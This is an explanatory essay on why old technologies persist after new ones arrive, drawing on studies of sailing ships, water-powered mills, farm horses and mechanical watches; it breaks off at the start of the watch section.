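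On the Great Lakes, steamers kept old sailing vessels in use by towing them. Lewis (2015), in *Transition from Sail to Steam on the Great Lakes*, shows that American steam tonnage there overtook sail in 1884. Yet sail tonnage was about the same in 1900 as in 1874, with most of the new tonnage in between being steam. Many of the "sailing" vessels were really barges with masts. Steamers pulled them, and their small crews set the sails in an emergency or to ease the load on the steamer. The official figures still counted these vessels as sail, though much less of the work of sailing them remained. The last working schooner built on the Lakes sank with its cargo in 1930.

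### Did the threat of steam improve sailing ships?

The "sailing ship effect" is the idea that an old technology improves because a new one threatens it. In a popular version, which Rickard's *The Sailing Ship Effect* attributes to W. H. Ward, sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after the steamship appeared than in the previous three hundred. If the effect is common, forecasters who compare a new technology with today's version of the old one will expect substitution too early.

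De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), in *The "sailing-ship effect" as a technological principle*, define the effect as improvement that people intentionally seek as a competing technology emerges. An improvement that merely comes after the threat is therefore not enough to show it. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, looked for firms that had deliberately sped up innovation in response to a radical new rival. He re-examined two supposedly classic cases and found the effect in neither. In a working-paper version from 2000, he concluded that the effect is probably rare, if it happens at all.

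Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, used quantitative evidence and a review of maritime history, and found that sailing ships had modernised before steamers became effective competitors. British sailing ships had already become about 50% faster between 1750 and 1830, according to Quartz's *The speed of Europe's 18th-century sailing ships is revamping historians' view*. The economist Tim Hatton, following an earlier historian, describes 1850 to 1875 as the greatest days of the sailing ship, which was after the first ocean steamers appeared. But Hatton was studying the voyage to Australia, where larger ships and clipper designs shortened the journey at a time when steamers could not yet compete for ordinary cargo over such a distance.

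The dispute is still open. *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2023) reported, from a new statistical analysis, that the effect did occur in the original case. Mendonça's later work with Damásio, *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (2022), also found a link between the two technologies, using the average size of British merchant ships from 1865 to 1914. Standard linear tests showed no influence in either direction. Damásio and Mendonça then sorted each year's growth into five bands, from very slow to very fast, and found that the band for steamers helped to predict the next year's band for sailing ships, but not the reverse.

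This is weak evidence of a deliberate response. It rests on about fifty annual figures and a single measure. The average size of sailing ships could also have risen without anyone designing a better one, because small sailing ships would have left the fleet as steamers took over the short routes they served. Builders of sailing ships and steamers were also using the same new hull materials.

Modern examples raise similar doubts. *The legend about sailing ship effects* applies the term to carmakers that kept improving conventional engines while moving slowly towards electric cars. Those firms also faced stricter emission rules, which would have given them a reason to improve their engines even without a rival technology.

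Old technologies often go on improving after a better one appears, whatever the reason, as older lithography machines did. Sailing ships became much cheaper to use while steam was replacing them. Harley calculated that freight rates for grain carried by sail from San Francisco fell by 4.3% a year between 1873 and 1890, which roughly halved them. Cheaper ships and other inputs account for 1.9 percentage points of the annual fall, partly because prices in general were falling. Larger ships contributed 0.9 points, lighter steel hulls 0.4, and smaller crews another 0.4, helped by labour-saving rigging and wire rope. The remaining 0.7 points may have come mostly from the telegraph, which let owners direct their ships to the ports with the most cargo.

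Several of these gains came from the same steelmaking and shipbuilding industries that were improving steamers. Steam freight rates from Bombay fell by 5.7% a year, only 1.4 percentage points faster than sail rates. Someone in 1873 who correctly predicted the cost of steam in 1890, but assumed that the cost of sail would stay the same, would have expected sailing ships to disappear from the longest routes much sooner than they did.

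## Why do firms keep old equipment, and even install more of it?

A shipowner ordering a vessel in 1870 could compare the full cost of a steamer with that of a sailing ship. But if an owner already had a sound sailing ship, it only had to earn more than it cost to sail. So it could make sense to keep a sailing ship on a route for which nobody would order a new one.

In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the economist Wilfred Salter asked how machines of very different ages could run side by side in the same industry. According to Harcourt's *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes*, Salter's answer was that an old machine has to cover only its running costs, while a new one has to cover its total costs, including a normal profit. An owner should therefore scrap a working machine only when its running cost exceeds the full cost of the new one.

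### Salter's scrapping rule

Suppose a new machine costs less to run than the old type but more to buy. The table gives the costs per unit of output.

| | Old machine, already installed | Old type, bought today | New machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Purchase cost, including normal profit | already spent | 3 | 4 |
| Cost that matters for the decision | 8 | 11 | 9 |

A new firm buys the new machine because its full cost is 9 per unit, compared with 11 for the old one. An existing firm already owns the old machine, so it compares that 9 with the old machine's running cost of 8 and keeps what it has. Both firms are right, even though the existing firm spends 3 more per unit on running costs than its new competitor.

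The result depends on the old purchase being a sunk cost, which is money already spent that the owner can't recover by selling or stopping. If the owner could sell the old machine for the equivalent of 2 per unit of its future output, keeping it would cost 10 per unit, counting the forgone sale price, and the owner should replace it.

An owner can also stop using an old machine without ever considering a replacement. Rashid (1991), who applied Salter's model to Malaysian industry in *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity*, points out that the total cost of the newest plants sets the market price. In our example, competition between owners of new machines brings the price down to 9, and the old machine still earns 1 per unit above its running cost of 8. If a better machine later brings the total cost down to 7.5, the price also falls to 7.5, and the old machine loses money on every unit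 it makes.

Wages also affect when firms replace equipment. Suppose wages make up 6 of the old machine's running cost of 8, and 3 of the new machine's running cost of 5. If wages rise by half and nothing else changes, the old machine's running cost rises to 11, which is more than the new machine's total cost of 10.5, so the owner should switch. Low wages keep old equipment in use, and Salter warned against letting declining industries pay less because they could not "afford" more. He thought this would preserve jobs in industries that ought to shrink.

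Rapid technical progress can give firms a reason to delay buying new equipment. Suppose a machine costs 1,000 today and would save a firm 100 a year, but the firm expects it to cost 800 next year. Waiting a year loses 100 in savings but takes 200 off the price. Ignoring interest, waiting is worthwhile as long as the price falls by more each year than the machine would save.

Salter's rule explains why firms keep old machines, but not why they would buy more of the old type, since nobody in the example would pay 11 for what a new machine does for 9. American mills in the nineteenth century took decades to move from water power to steam, even though new firms constantly replaced old ones. If Salter's rule were the only factor, that turnover would have made the change quick.

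### Water and steam in American mills

*Gaining Steam* (2025) provides the best evidence on these mills. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues digitised the surviving handwritten returns of the US Census of Manufactures for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880, which recorded each establishment's name, sales and source of power. Their main sample has about 80,000 records of flour and lumber mills in 689 counties, counting a mill once for each census it appears in. They then linked the records by hand to follow individual mills from one census to the next.

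New mills were about four times as likely to use steam as existing water mills were to switch to it. In 1860, 29% of the mills opened since the previous census used steam, compared with 8% of the surviving mills that had used water ten years earlier. By 1880 the figures were 47% and about 12%, so more than half of new mills in the 1870s still opened with water power.

Many flour mills had good reason to use water power. Steam made it cheaper to produce each extra sack of flour, but it had high fixed costs, which don't depend on how much a mill produces. Even a small steam mill employed a full-time engineer and a fireman, and it burned about the same amount of fuel all day. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam reduced the cost of extra output by 9% but nearly tripled the fixed costs of operating, from $269 to $757 a year. If output stayed the same, the saving would cover the extra $488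 only for a mill that spent more than about $5,400 a year on labour and materials. The typical mill in 1850 had sales of only about $2,500. A steam mill could also cut its price and sell more, which lowered the threshold, but many mills were still too small.

Steam power was also more expensive to buy than water power at first. Its estimated purchase price started at about $1,030, or 2.4 times the price of water power in an average county, and eventually fell to about $220, roughly half the price of water power. As the price fell, steam became worthwhile for smaller and smaller mills.

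### Using rivers to identify the effect

Simply comparing counties with and without steam could mislead, because growing demand for flour might attract both steam engines and new mills. Hornbeck and colleagues used the shape of the land instead, because they needed something that affected the cost of water power but was otherwise unrelated to the growth of milling.

The power available from a stretch of river is proportional to its flow multiplied by the height it falls. Hornbeck and colleagues calculated this for each stretch from modern data on elevation and natural flow. They used flow in the three driest months, since most millers wanted power all year, and left out rivers too wide to dam. They also controlled separately for each county's total flow and ruggedness, and for its access to transport and coal. Their comparison therefore relies on differences in where rivers run. If two counties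 have equally large rivers and equally hilly land, the one whose rivers run through its hills has more water power.

In 1850, counties with one standard deviation less potential for water power had 65% fewer water mills, and the share of their mills using steam was 9 percentage points higher. Over the next ten years, that share rose by 7 points more than in other counties, and their number of mills grew by about 22% more.

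Scarce water power had a much larger effect on new mills than on existing ones. In each decade, it made new mills 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to use steam, but existing water mills only 3 to 5 points more likely to switch to steam. This gap is consistent with owners of water wheels facing a cost that new millers did not. Selection may explain part of it, since millers who had chosen water power in a county with little of it probably had some of the better sites.

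Existing mills also closed more often where steam spread faster. In the 1850s, their survival rate was 24% lower in the counties with less water power, although milling as a whole was growing faster there. Salter's price mechanism may explain this. The only usable price data are from 1880 and cover mills that made a single product. Among these, steam mills charged about 6% less for lumber and 1% less for flour than water mills.

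### What it cost to switch

A switching cost is what a current user must pay or give up to change technology, beyond what a new user pays. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching to steam cost a water mill roughly two months' revenue. A new mill that chose steam avoided spending about $433 on water power, but an existing mill had already spent that money on wheels, dams and channels and couldn't recover it by switching. This sunk investment makes up 93% of the estimated switching cost. The rest, such as refitting the building, comes to about $34.

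Hornbeck and colleagues assumed that old water equipment had no resale value, and the 93% partly depends on that assumption. The assumption is plausible for a dam or a wheel built into a mill. If owners could recover some of their money, refitting and other obstacles would have to explain more of the gap between new and existing mills.

Local histories suggest that mill owners kept using water power partly because they had already invested in it. The Luckenbach brothers of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, found that their creek gave too little power for their growing business, but they installed steam engines only in 1877, after a fire had destroyed the original mill and the equipment that had made it worth staying with water. Other owners switched when they lost their water rights or needed more power than their stream could give.

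Another explanation is that some millers preferred water. Hornbeck and colleagues looked at mills that appeared in all four censuses, starting with water, ending with steam and using each in two censuses. If switching cost nothing and owners differed only in taste, many of these mills should have gone from water to steam, back to water, and then to steam again. Nearly all switched just once. However, steam was getting cheaper, which weakens this evidence because it would favour a single switch even if switching were free.

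Some characteristics of owners were related to their choice of power. *Technological Stickiness* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the data and matched about 30,000 mills to the population census. Of these mills, 20% used steam. Mills with immigrant owners were about 8 percentage points more likely to use it, and those run by professional millers about 4 points more likely. These differences are much smaller than the gap between new and existing mills.

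### Recurring lock-in

If switching costs had held back only the mills that were open when steam arrived, the delay in adopting steam would have been short, because only about a fifth to a quarter of water mills survived from one census to the next. Only 2% of the mills active in 1880 had existed in 1850.

Hornbeck and colleagues explain the slow shift from water to steam by what they call recurring lock-in, in which new firms start with the old technology and switching costs then keep them on it. In their three-period model, water is the only power source in period 1. Steam arrives unexpectedly in period 2, at a high price, and becomes cheaper in period 3, as everyone expected. More productive mills are larger, so they gain more from steam.

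In an invented example, water power costs 400 to install, while steam costs 1,000 in period 2 and 700 in period 3. A new mill needs one or the other, so choosing steam costs it an extra 600 in period 2 or 300 in period 3. A mill that already has a water wheel must pay the full 1,000 or 700 to install steam. In this example, a given mill gains the same total amount from steam whenever it installs it.

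| Mill's total gain from steam | New mill in period 2 | New mill in period 3 | Existing water mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 | Water | Water | Never switches |
| 300 to 600 | Water | Steam | Never switches |
| 600 to 700 | Steam | Steam | Never switches |
| 700 to 1,000 | Steam | Steam | Switches in period 3 |
| Over 1,000 | Steam | Steam | Switches in period 2 |

For example, a mill that would gain 500 from steam chooses water if it opens in period 2, because steam would cost 600 more. An identical mill that opens in period 3 chooses steam, because the extra cost is now only 300. But the mill that opened in period 2 stays with water, because switching would cost 700 for a gain of 500. Even if every mill from period 1 had closed by then, some of the mills that replaced them would still be locked in to water.

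In this example, water is still the better choice for the miller in period 2, even if the miller knows exactly how far the price of steam will fall. Better information about the future of the technology would therefore not have prevented the lock-in.

Mills can also become locked in after the price of steam stops falling. A miller may open a small water-powered mill, then gain enough customers that a new mill of the same size would use steam. In a fuller model that includes such growth, Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that a third of the mills that would have chosen steam as new firms were locked into water in 1850. The proportion eventually settles at a sixth.

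In the same model, steam would have reached 30% of mills in 1854 if water mills could have recovered the full price of their water equipment and had faced no other switching costs, and in 1877 if switching had been impossible. The actual steam share was roughly halfway between the two cases, so switching costs delayed steam by less than 23 years. NBER's *Gaining Steam* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the study, puts the actual delay at more than two decades, which seems too long.

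Good water power was therefore a lasting obstacle to steam. In the model, a county with less water power reaches the average county's final steam share 38 years earlier, partly because steam is more useful there and partly because fewer mills have a water wheel to abandon. A forecaster should expect slower substitution where the old technology works well and many firms have recently invested in it.

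In a simulation by Hornbeck and colleagues, a one-year programme that paid millers for their old water equipment doubled the steam share immediately, but the share returned to its previous path within 15 years, as new mills opened with water power and became locked in. The programme was still worth its cost in the model, because mills became more productive as their neighbours adopted steam and local knowledge of it grew. Without that benefit to neighbours, the programme lost money overall, because it paid millers to abandon equipment that was still worth using.

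### If the new technology had been cheap to install

The most important result for forecasting comes from another simulation, in which Hornbeck and colleagues kept the switching costs but changed the type of new technology. They compared two imaginary technologies, each of which half of the mills would eventually use. One resembles steam, with a high purchase price and a low cost per unit of output. The other is cheap to install but costs more per unit. The table shows how long each one takes to reach 47% of mills, close to its final share.

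| Technology already in use | New technology | Time to reach 47% of mills |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to install | Expensive to install, cheaper to use | 16 years |
| Cheap to install | Equivalent to the old one | 3 years |
| Expensive to install | Cheap to install, more expensive to use | Within the first year |

Small new firms account for much of the difference. When the new technology is expensive to install, they start with the old one, and some later grow to a size at which they would have chosen the new one. When the new technology is cheap to install, they start with it. Without switching costs, every new technology in the table would reach its final share immediately. The long delay requires both high fixed costs and switching costs.

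Forecasters who consider only existing firms' investment in the old technology could therefore predict a long delay when there will be none. They also need to know which technology a small new firm would choose. Hornbeck and colleagues mention cloud computing and large language models as recent technologies that small firms can use without a large fixed investment, and heat pumps as one with high fixed costs.

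The simulation measures adoption by the number of mills rather than by their output. The mills that adopt the cheap technology in the first year are mostly small, and some can profit only until competition lowers prices. The new technology's share of production would therefore be lower than its share of mills. The simulation also assumes that half of the mills will keep the old technology in the end, so fast early adoption in the simulation does not lead to complete replacement.

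### How far the mills are a guide to other industries

Flour and lumber mills were unusual in that most served local customers, because their products were perishable or expensive to move. A very efficient steam mill could take business from its neighbours but not from water mills several counties away. In an industry with a national market, a few large firms with the new technology could drive out old equipment much faster. Flour milling began to concentrate in Minneapolis in the 1880s, after new machinery made flour that kept longer.

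Changing the power source also left most of the mill's work unchanged. Steam and water turned the same machinery, and the mill bought the same grain and sold the same flour. That is probably why the estimated cost of switching, apart from the sunk investment, is so small. Firms that must retrain staff, find new suppliers or reorganise production could face much larger costs, even if they have no equipment to abandon.

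The turnover figures also need some caution, because Hornbeck and colleagues count a mill as new when its ownership changes completely and can't see whether the new owner built it or bought it. Local histories suggest that most of the mills recorded as closed did stop working. But some of the "new" water mills were probably old ones, bought with the wheel and dam already in place. To that extent, the 2% figure understates how long equipment lasted, and Salter's rule explains more of water power's survival than recurring lock-in does.

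## How can an old technology stay common after investment in it has collapsed?

Horses stayed common on American farms for decades after most new spending on farm power had shifted to tractors. Unlike a dam built to power a mill, horses could be sold when a farmer bought a tractor, and those sold to other farmers went on working.

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of the tractor's spread. It fell steadily from 1925 and was below 3 million by 1960. Horses left cities and mines much faster, with the number off farms falling from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Farmers had about a million tractors by 1929 and more than 4.5 million by 1960.

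How far tractors had replaced horses at any date depends on the measure:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of pulling power on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

In 1940, more than three-quarters of farms had no tractor, yet tractors provided nearly two-thirds of the pulling power, because larger farms had bought them first and one tractor could pull as much as several horses. By share of power, the takeover time was a little over 30 years. This measure probably overstates the tractor's share of the work, because it counts how much tractors could pull rather than how much they did. Total power on farms rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960 while the harvested area hardly changed, so much of the new capacity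 must have stood idle for most of the year.

### The price of a horse and the cost of rearing one

Horse breeding was a specialised business. Only 1.5% of farms kept a stallion in 1920, and breeders in and around Missouri supplied horses and mules to much of the country. A breeder had to feed a colt for about three years before it could do a full day's work, so the decision to breed depended on what he expected horses to be worth later.

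Olmstead and Rhode measured the incentive to breed horses by dividing the price of a mature horse by the cost of rearing one. This ratio is similar to Tobin's q, which economists use to compare the market price of an asset with the cost of producing another.

Suppose rearing a horse costs $120. If grown horses sell for $150, the ratio of price to rearing cost is 1.25 and breeding is profitable. If the price falls to $90, the ratio is 0.75. Buying a horse then costs less than rearing one, so breeders stop producing colts. But a farmer who already owns a horse will keep it if its work is worth more than its feed, its care and the $90 it would fetch.

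Olmstead and Rhode estimated rearing costs from a 1912 government survey of what it cost to raise a horse to age three, which they updated using the prices of grain, hay, labour, land and credit. They compared the resulting ratio with the breeding rate, the number of colts under a year old divided by the total number of animals. Both fell sharply in the early 1920s, recovered a little in the mid-1930s and fell again from the end of that decade. A lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the breeding rate by roughly 7 to 9% over about three years.

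The cost estimates depend heavily on one survey, but other records also show breeders leaving the business. In six important breeding states, registrations of stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s they were typically below a third of their level ten years earlier. Registration cost very little in most states, so owners had no reason to stop registering animals unless they had given up breeding. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the population.

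By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the new power capacity that farmers added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. At the same time, 84% of farms still had horses or mules and only 7% had a tractor.

Arithmetic shows how both could be true. In a stable population of 20 million animals that each live exactly 15 years, 1.33 million are born and 1.33 million die each year. If births suddenly halve, the population shrinks by only about 670,000 a year. After ten years, 13.3 million animals remain, two-thirds of the original number, and their average age has risen from 7.5 years to 8.75 because fewer of them are young.

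The real animals aged even more, from an average of about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. However, the average age of tractors also rose, from about 3 years in the early 1920s to 8.5 in the mid-1930s, as the first large batches of machines grew old. An ageing stock therefore signals decline only if few new units are being added.

### How tractors made horses cheaper

As farmers bought tractors, they needed fewer horses, and the price of horses fell. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Some of that fall probably came from the crash in farm prices after the First World War, which also hurt tractor sales.

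Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and before 1920 the animals on farms consumed the output of about 22% of harvested cropland. When a tractor replaced a team, the farmer could use that land to grow crops for sale. The extra supply pushed down crop prices, including the price of feed, which was the largest expense of keeping a horse.

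In the earlier example, Salter's scrapping rule implied that an owner who could sell the old machine for the equivalent of 2 per unit should replace it. But if many owners sell at once and the old machine fetches only 0.5, keeping it costs 8.5 per unit, less than the new machine's 9, so the owner should keep it. Similarly, the first farmers to switch got a good price for their horses, but their sales lowered the price for the remaining farmers, who then had less reason to switch. Wages could fall in a similar way where people compete with machines, although workers can refuse low pay.

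The same adjustment explains why, over several decades, studies kept finding little difference between the cost of farming with tractors and with horses. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the price of horses had fallen far enough to keep the existing animals worth using. At that price, breeders could not afford to replace them. A displaced technology can therefore look competitive on cost until its last units wear out.

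Horses moved between regions, so tractor adoption in one region could delay it in another. In the southern states from Kentucky to Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920 as northern farms and cities gave up their animals. Company records show that Caterpillar's tractor dealers in California shipped horses they took as trade-ins to the South to keep them off the local market. Cheap animals were reaching southern farmers just as manufacturers introduced tractors suitable for cotton.

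Southern farmers had other reasons to delay buying tractors. Their farms were small, and because tractors couldn't pick cotton, landowners kept workers on annual contracts to be sure of having enough pickers. White's encyclopedia history of the tractor dates the start of its spread in the South to a smaller, cheaper model that went on sale in 1934. Olmstead and Rhode don't estimate how much of the delay came from cheap horses and mules, so it is safest to treat the animals' low price as one cause among several.

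Few owners sent their unwanted horses to slaughter. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected meat plants. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode think this attachment to the animals slowed their replacement.

### Early tractors could do only some of the work

Other farmers kept horses because they still needed them. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. Early tractors were good at ploughing, the farm job that took the most power, but they were too low and heavy to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton without crushing the plants.

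*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) quotes a 1922 study which found that the usual type of tractor could do 77% of field operations for common grains such as wheat, but only 38% for row crops such as corn. A corn farmer needed four to six horses for the jobs a tractor couldn't do, and five or six horses were enough to run the whole farm, so a tractor would have replaced one or two horses at most.

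International Harvester began selling the Farmall, the first successful general-purpose tractor, in 1925, after almost cancelling the project in 1921. The Farmall stood high enough to pass over growing plants, and farmers could adjust its wheel spacing to fit the rows. Ford, then the market leader, had no equivalent. General-purpose models made up more than 85% of the tractors that the main manufacturers produced between 1933 and 1940.

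If adoption depended on the range of jobs a tractor could do, wheat farmers should have bought tractors first, and corn farmers should have caught up after the Farmall arrived. Gross tested this with data from about 1,000 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat, and the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. The result held after Gross controlled for farm size, credit conditions, climate and distance from dealers. The age of the tractors in use in 1940 also fits this explanation. Farms with tractors in wheat counties were much more likely to have one built before 1930, while those in corn counties were more likely to have one built after 1935.

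Gross calculates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn regions as in wheat regions, about 26% more Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930. A lower price could have persuaded some corn farmers to buy a tractor for ploughing, but they would still have had to feed a team of horses all year for the other work. Over the next fifteen years, engineers removed the remaining reasons to keep horses. Rubber tyres, for instance, made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse for any job.

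### Did farmers adopt tractors too slowly?

In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri argue that the pace at which farmers adopted the tractor needs no special explanation, such as a shortage of credit, though many economists have thought it slow enough to need one. In their model, farmers can rent any number of tractors, horses and workers each year at the going price, so their past choices don't constrain them. If such farmers would have adopted tractors as fast as real farmers did, the real pace was not too slow.

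Changes in tractors and in farm wages drive the model. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate from the prices and features of tractors sold between 1920 and 1955 that average quality more than doubled, while the real price rose only modestly. Farming with horses took more labour, so it was most attractive when wages were low. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. With these figures, the model closely reproduces the S-shaped rise in the number of tractors.

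When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, their model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they held tractor quality at its 1910 level, the model predicted far too few throughout, especially after 1940. They consider wages the more important cause, but these two results don't clearly support that ranking.

They also held the price of horses at its 1910 level, which hardly affected tractor adoption because the animals were a small part of the cost of farming with horses. This contradicts Olmstead and Rhode, who blame falling horse prices for some of the delay. But the test isn't decisive, because it seems to have changed only the price of the animals, not of their feed, which Olmstead and Rhode consider the larger expense. The model also covers the whole country, so it can't show whether cheap horses from the North delayed tractors in the South.

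The model's close fit is less convincing because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the numbers of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960. They also smoothed the price data over five years, partly to make up for leaving out adjustment costs. The model fits horses much worse than tractors. It predicts a far steeper fall in the number of horses after 1940 than occurred, because farmers in the model drop horses as soon as wages rise. In reality, the existing horses were still alive after wages rose, and their price could fall until someone found them worth feeding.

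The model is therefore most convincing on why farmers did not buy tractors sooner, while the evidence on breeding explains why horses remained after farmers had turned to tractors. The two accounts are compatible except on horse prices. Olmstead and Rhode also attribute most of the tractor's spread to changes over time, including better designs, and they think the market for horses worked well. The county data support Gross's objection that the model treats quality as a single number that rises everywhere at once, although the same tractor was useful to a wheat farmer and nearly useless to a corn farmer.

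As of 1925, tractors had spread slowly mainly because they were not yet the better choice for many farms, rather than because farmers were stubborn.

### New investment turns before the stock does

The decline of the farm horse appeared in some figures more than thirty years before it appeared in others:

| Change | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Registrations of breeding males peak | 1915 |
| Total number of horses and mules on farms peaks | 1918 |
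| Number of working-age animals peaks | 1923 |
| Breeding falls below replacement | by 1923 |
| Horses are 15 to 30% of new power capacity | mid-1920s |
| Tractors provide half of pulling power | mid-1930s |
| Farms with tractors outnumber farms with horses or mules | early 1950s |

The number of horses old enough to work kept rising for five years after the total number of horses had peaked, because colts born in the 1910s were still growing up. In 1923 there were more working horses than ever, even though breeders were already leaving the business.

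New investment also distinguishes old technologies that are still common but have different prospects. Water mills were still common in the 1870s, as horses were in the 1920s. But more than half of new flour and lumber mills still used water power, whereas farmers were putting most of their new investment into tractors. Water power still had a future in small mills, but farm horses had very little. For jobs, the comparable early indicator is hiring, particularly of young workers.

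Investment figures can mislead because they swing with the economy. In 1932 and 1933, the horse's share of new capacity jumped because farmers had almost stopped buying tractors. Breeding recovered somewhat later in the decade, which could have looked like a revival. The figures also leave out second-hand sales, so they miss the southern farmer who bought a used northern mule and put off buying a tractor. Forecasters need several years of data to tell a lasting change from a bad year, and even then they can't know from the data how large the final niche will be.

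### What horses do now

The United States has more horses today than in 1960, although they do much less of the country's work. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* counted 2.41 million horses and ponies on farms, plus about 258,000 mules, burros and donkeys. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* puts the number of horses on and off farms at 6.65 million. That is down from 7.2 million in 2017, according to Equus' *AHC releases results of 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study*.

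The two totals differ mainly because the government census covers only working farms. It leaves out boarding, training and riding stables, as the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) explains. The industry's figure is an estimate from household surveys, so it is less certain than a count.

Most of these animals are for riding, racing and showing. In a 2015 survey by the USDA's animal health service, APHIS, 47% of the places that kept horses or similar animals used them mainly for pleasure and 25% mainly for farm or ranch work. The farm and ranch share was 19% in 1998, but APHIS regards the two figures as similar, given the margin of error. These are shares of places, not of animals. DRGNews' *USDA to begin National Animal Health Monitoring System study* (2026) reported that the USDA planned to begin a new national study in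 August 2026, which should update them. Work makes up a much smaller share of the economic impact. The American Horse Council credits racing, recreation and competition with about $37 billion each, and traditional work with $6.4 billion.

The number of horses no longer measures how much people still use them for power. Registrations of Thoroughbred foals, bred mostly for racing, rose from about 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while farmers were getting rid of their draft teams.

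Some farmers still plough with horses. Many Amish communities use horses or mules for fieldwork and transport, and *Amish Animal Traction* (Stoltzfus, 2022) describes how they make the horse-drawn equipment they need. The Amish and conservative Mennonites together number around 411,000, according to Penn State Extension's *Working with Plain Sect Growers*, but not all of them farm this way, because their communities differ in which technologies they accept.

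## Why do some buyers go on paying for the old way?

Some buyers want the old thing itself, even though something newer does the practical job better. People who ride horses for pleasure, for example, won't stop because cars improve. Sailing ships, by contrast, kept the longest cargo routes because they were cheaper there, so better steamers could eventually take those routes. Technical progress alone can't remove a niche that rests on preference, but such a niche still depends on buyers' tastes and incomes, and on whether they can tell the old thing from an imitation.

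### Retreat and relocation

A firm that makes the old technology can try to improve it enough to hold off the new one, or it can give up most of the market and look for buyers who will stay. Adner and Snow (2010), in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, call the first strategy racing and the second retreat. Makers of electric typewriters raced against the word processor by adding spell checkers and full-line erasing. In *A new Strategy for old Technologies*, an article for managers, Adner and Snow write that such efforts usually only postpone the old technology's displacement.

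A firm can retreat in two ways. It can retrench, keeping the part of its old market that the new technology serves badly. Magnetic tape lost most computer storage to disk drives, but StorageTek kept a profitable business in tape for very large archives. A firm can also relocate to a different market. The owners of the old sailing ships sold cargo transport, whereas the Swedish boatbuilder Linjett sells sailing boats to leisure sailors.

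Retrenched and relocated niches need different forecasts. A retrenched niche is what remains of the old market, so it can't be larger than that market was, and the new technology may still take it. The size of a relocated niche has little to do with the old market. For example, the number of leisure sailors doesn't depend on how much grain sailing ships once carried.

Adner and Snow also argue that a new technology reveals hidden differences among buyers. When every watch was mechanical, a buyer who wanted to catch trains and a buyer who wanted a beautiful object bought similar things, so nobody could tell them apart from sales figures. Once a cheaper and more accurate watch went on sale, only the second kept buying mechanical ones. Sales before a substitution are therefore a poor guide for forecasting how many buyers will remain after it.

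MIT Sloan Management Review's *A new look at older technologies* summarises their view as a case for considering retreat, which firms often overlook, rather than as advice for most firms to do it.

### Why the last firms can do well in a shrinking market

In *When firms may benefit from sticking with an old technology*, Xu Li, a management researcher at the London School of Economics, found that firms that keep an old technology can recover after an initial decline. Li used archival data on makers of traditional Chinese medicine in China during the 1990s. The performance of firms that kept the old technology fell as the first competitors adopted the new one, then rose again, sometimes above its earlier level, once most competitors had switched.

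Strategic Management Society's *Sticking with old technology can be a strategic move* explains the recovery by the departure of competitors. An invented example shows how this can happen while the market collapses:

| Firms still using the old technology | Buyers who still want it | Buyers per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 12 | 360 | 30 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 |

Although 88% of the buyers have left, the two remaining firms each have more customers than they started with. They can probably also charge more, since loyal buyers have few alternatives. A thriving firm is therefore poor evidence that its technology is thriving, and no evidence that the people who worked for the other eighteen firms found similar work.

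Li became interested in the question after interviewing managers whose firms had done well without changing, and describes the result as an "existence proof". It shows that firms can do well without changing, but not how often they do. Some popular examples are even weaker evidence. The Strategic Management Society also reports that daily searches for Nokia flip phones rose by 243% in May 2023, but people who search for a phone may not buy one, and a large percentage rise can start from a very small number.

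### Mechanical watches after quartz

The Swiss mechanical watch is the best-known case of an old technology that recovered. A mechanical watch keeps time with a spring and a balance wheel, and a quartz watch with an electrically driven crystal. Seiko's first quartz wristwatch cost $1,250 in 1969, about as much as a small car, according to Works in Progress' *Watch men* (2025). Within a decade Seiko had cut its prices to 2 or 3% of that, and quartz had become a cheaper and more accurate way to keep time. Quartz watches drift by a few seconds a month, while even fine mechanical ones drift by seconds a day.

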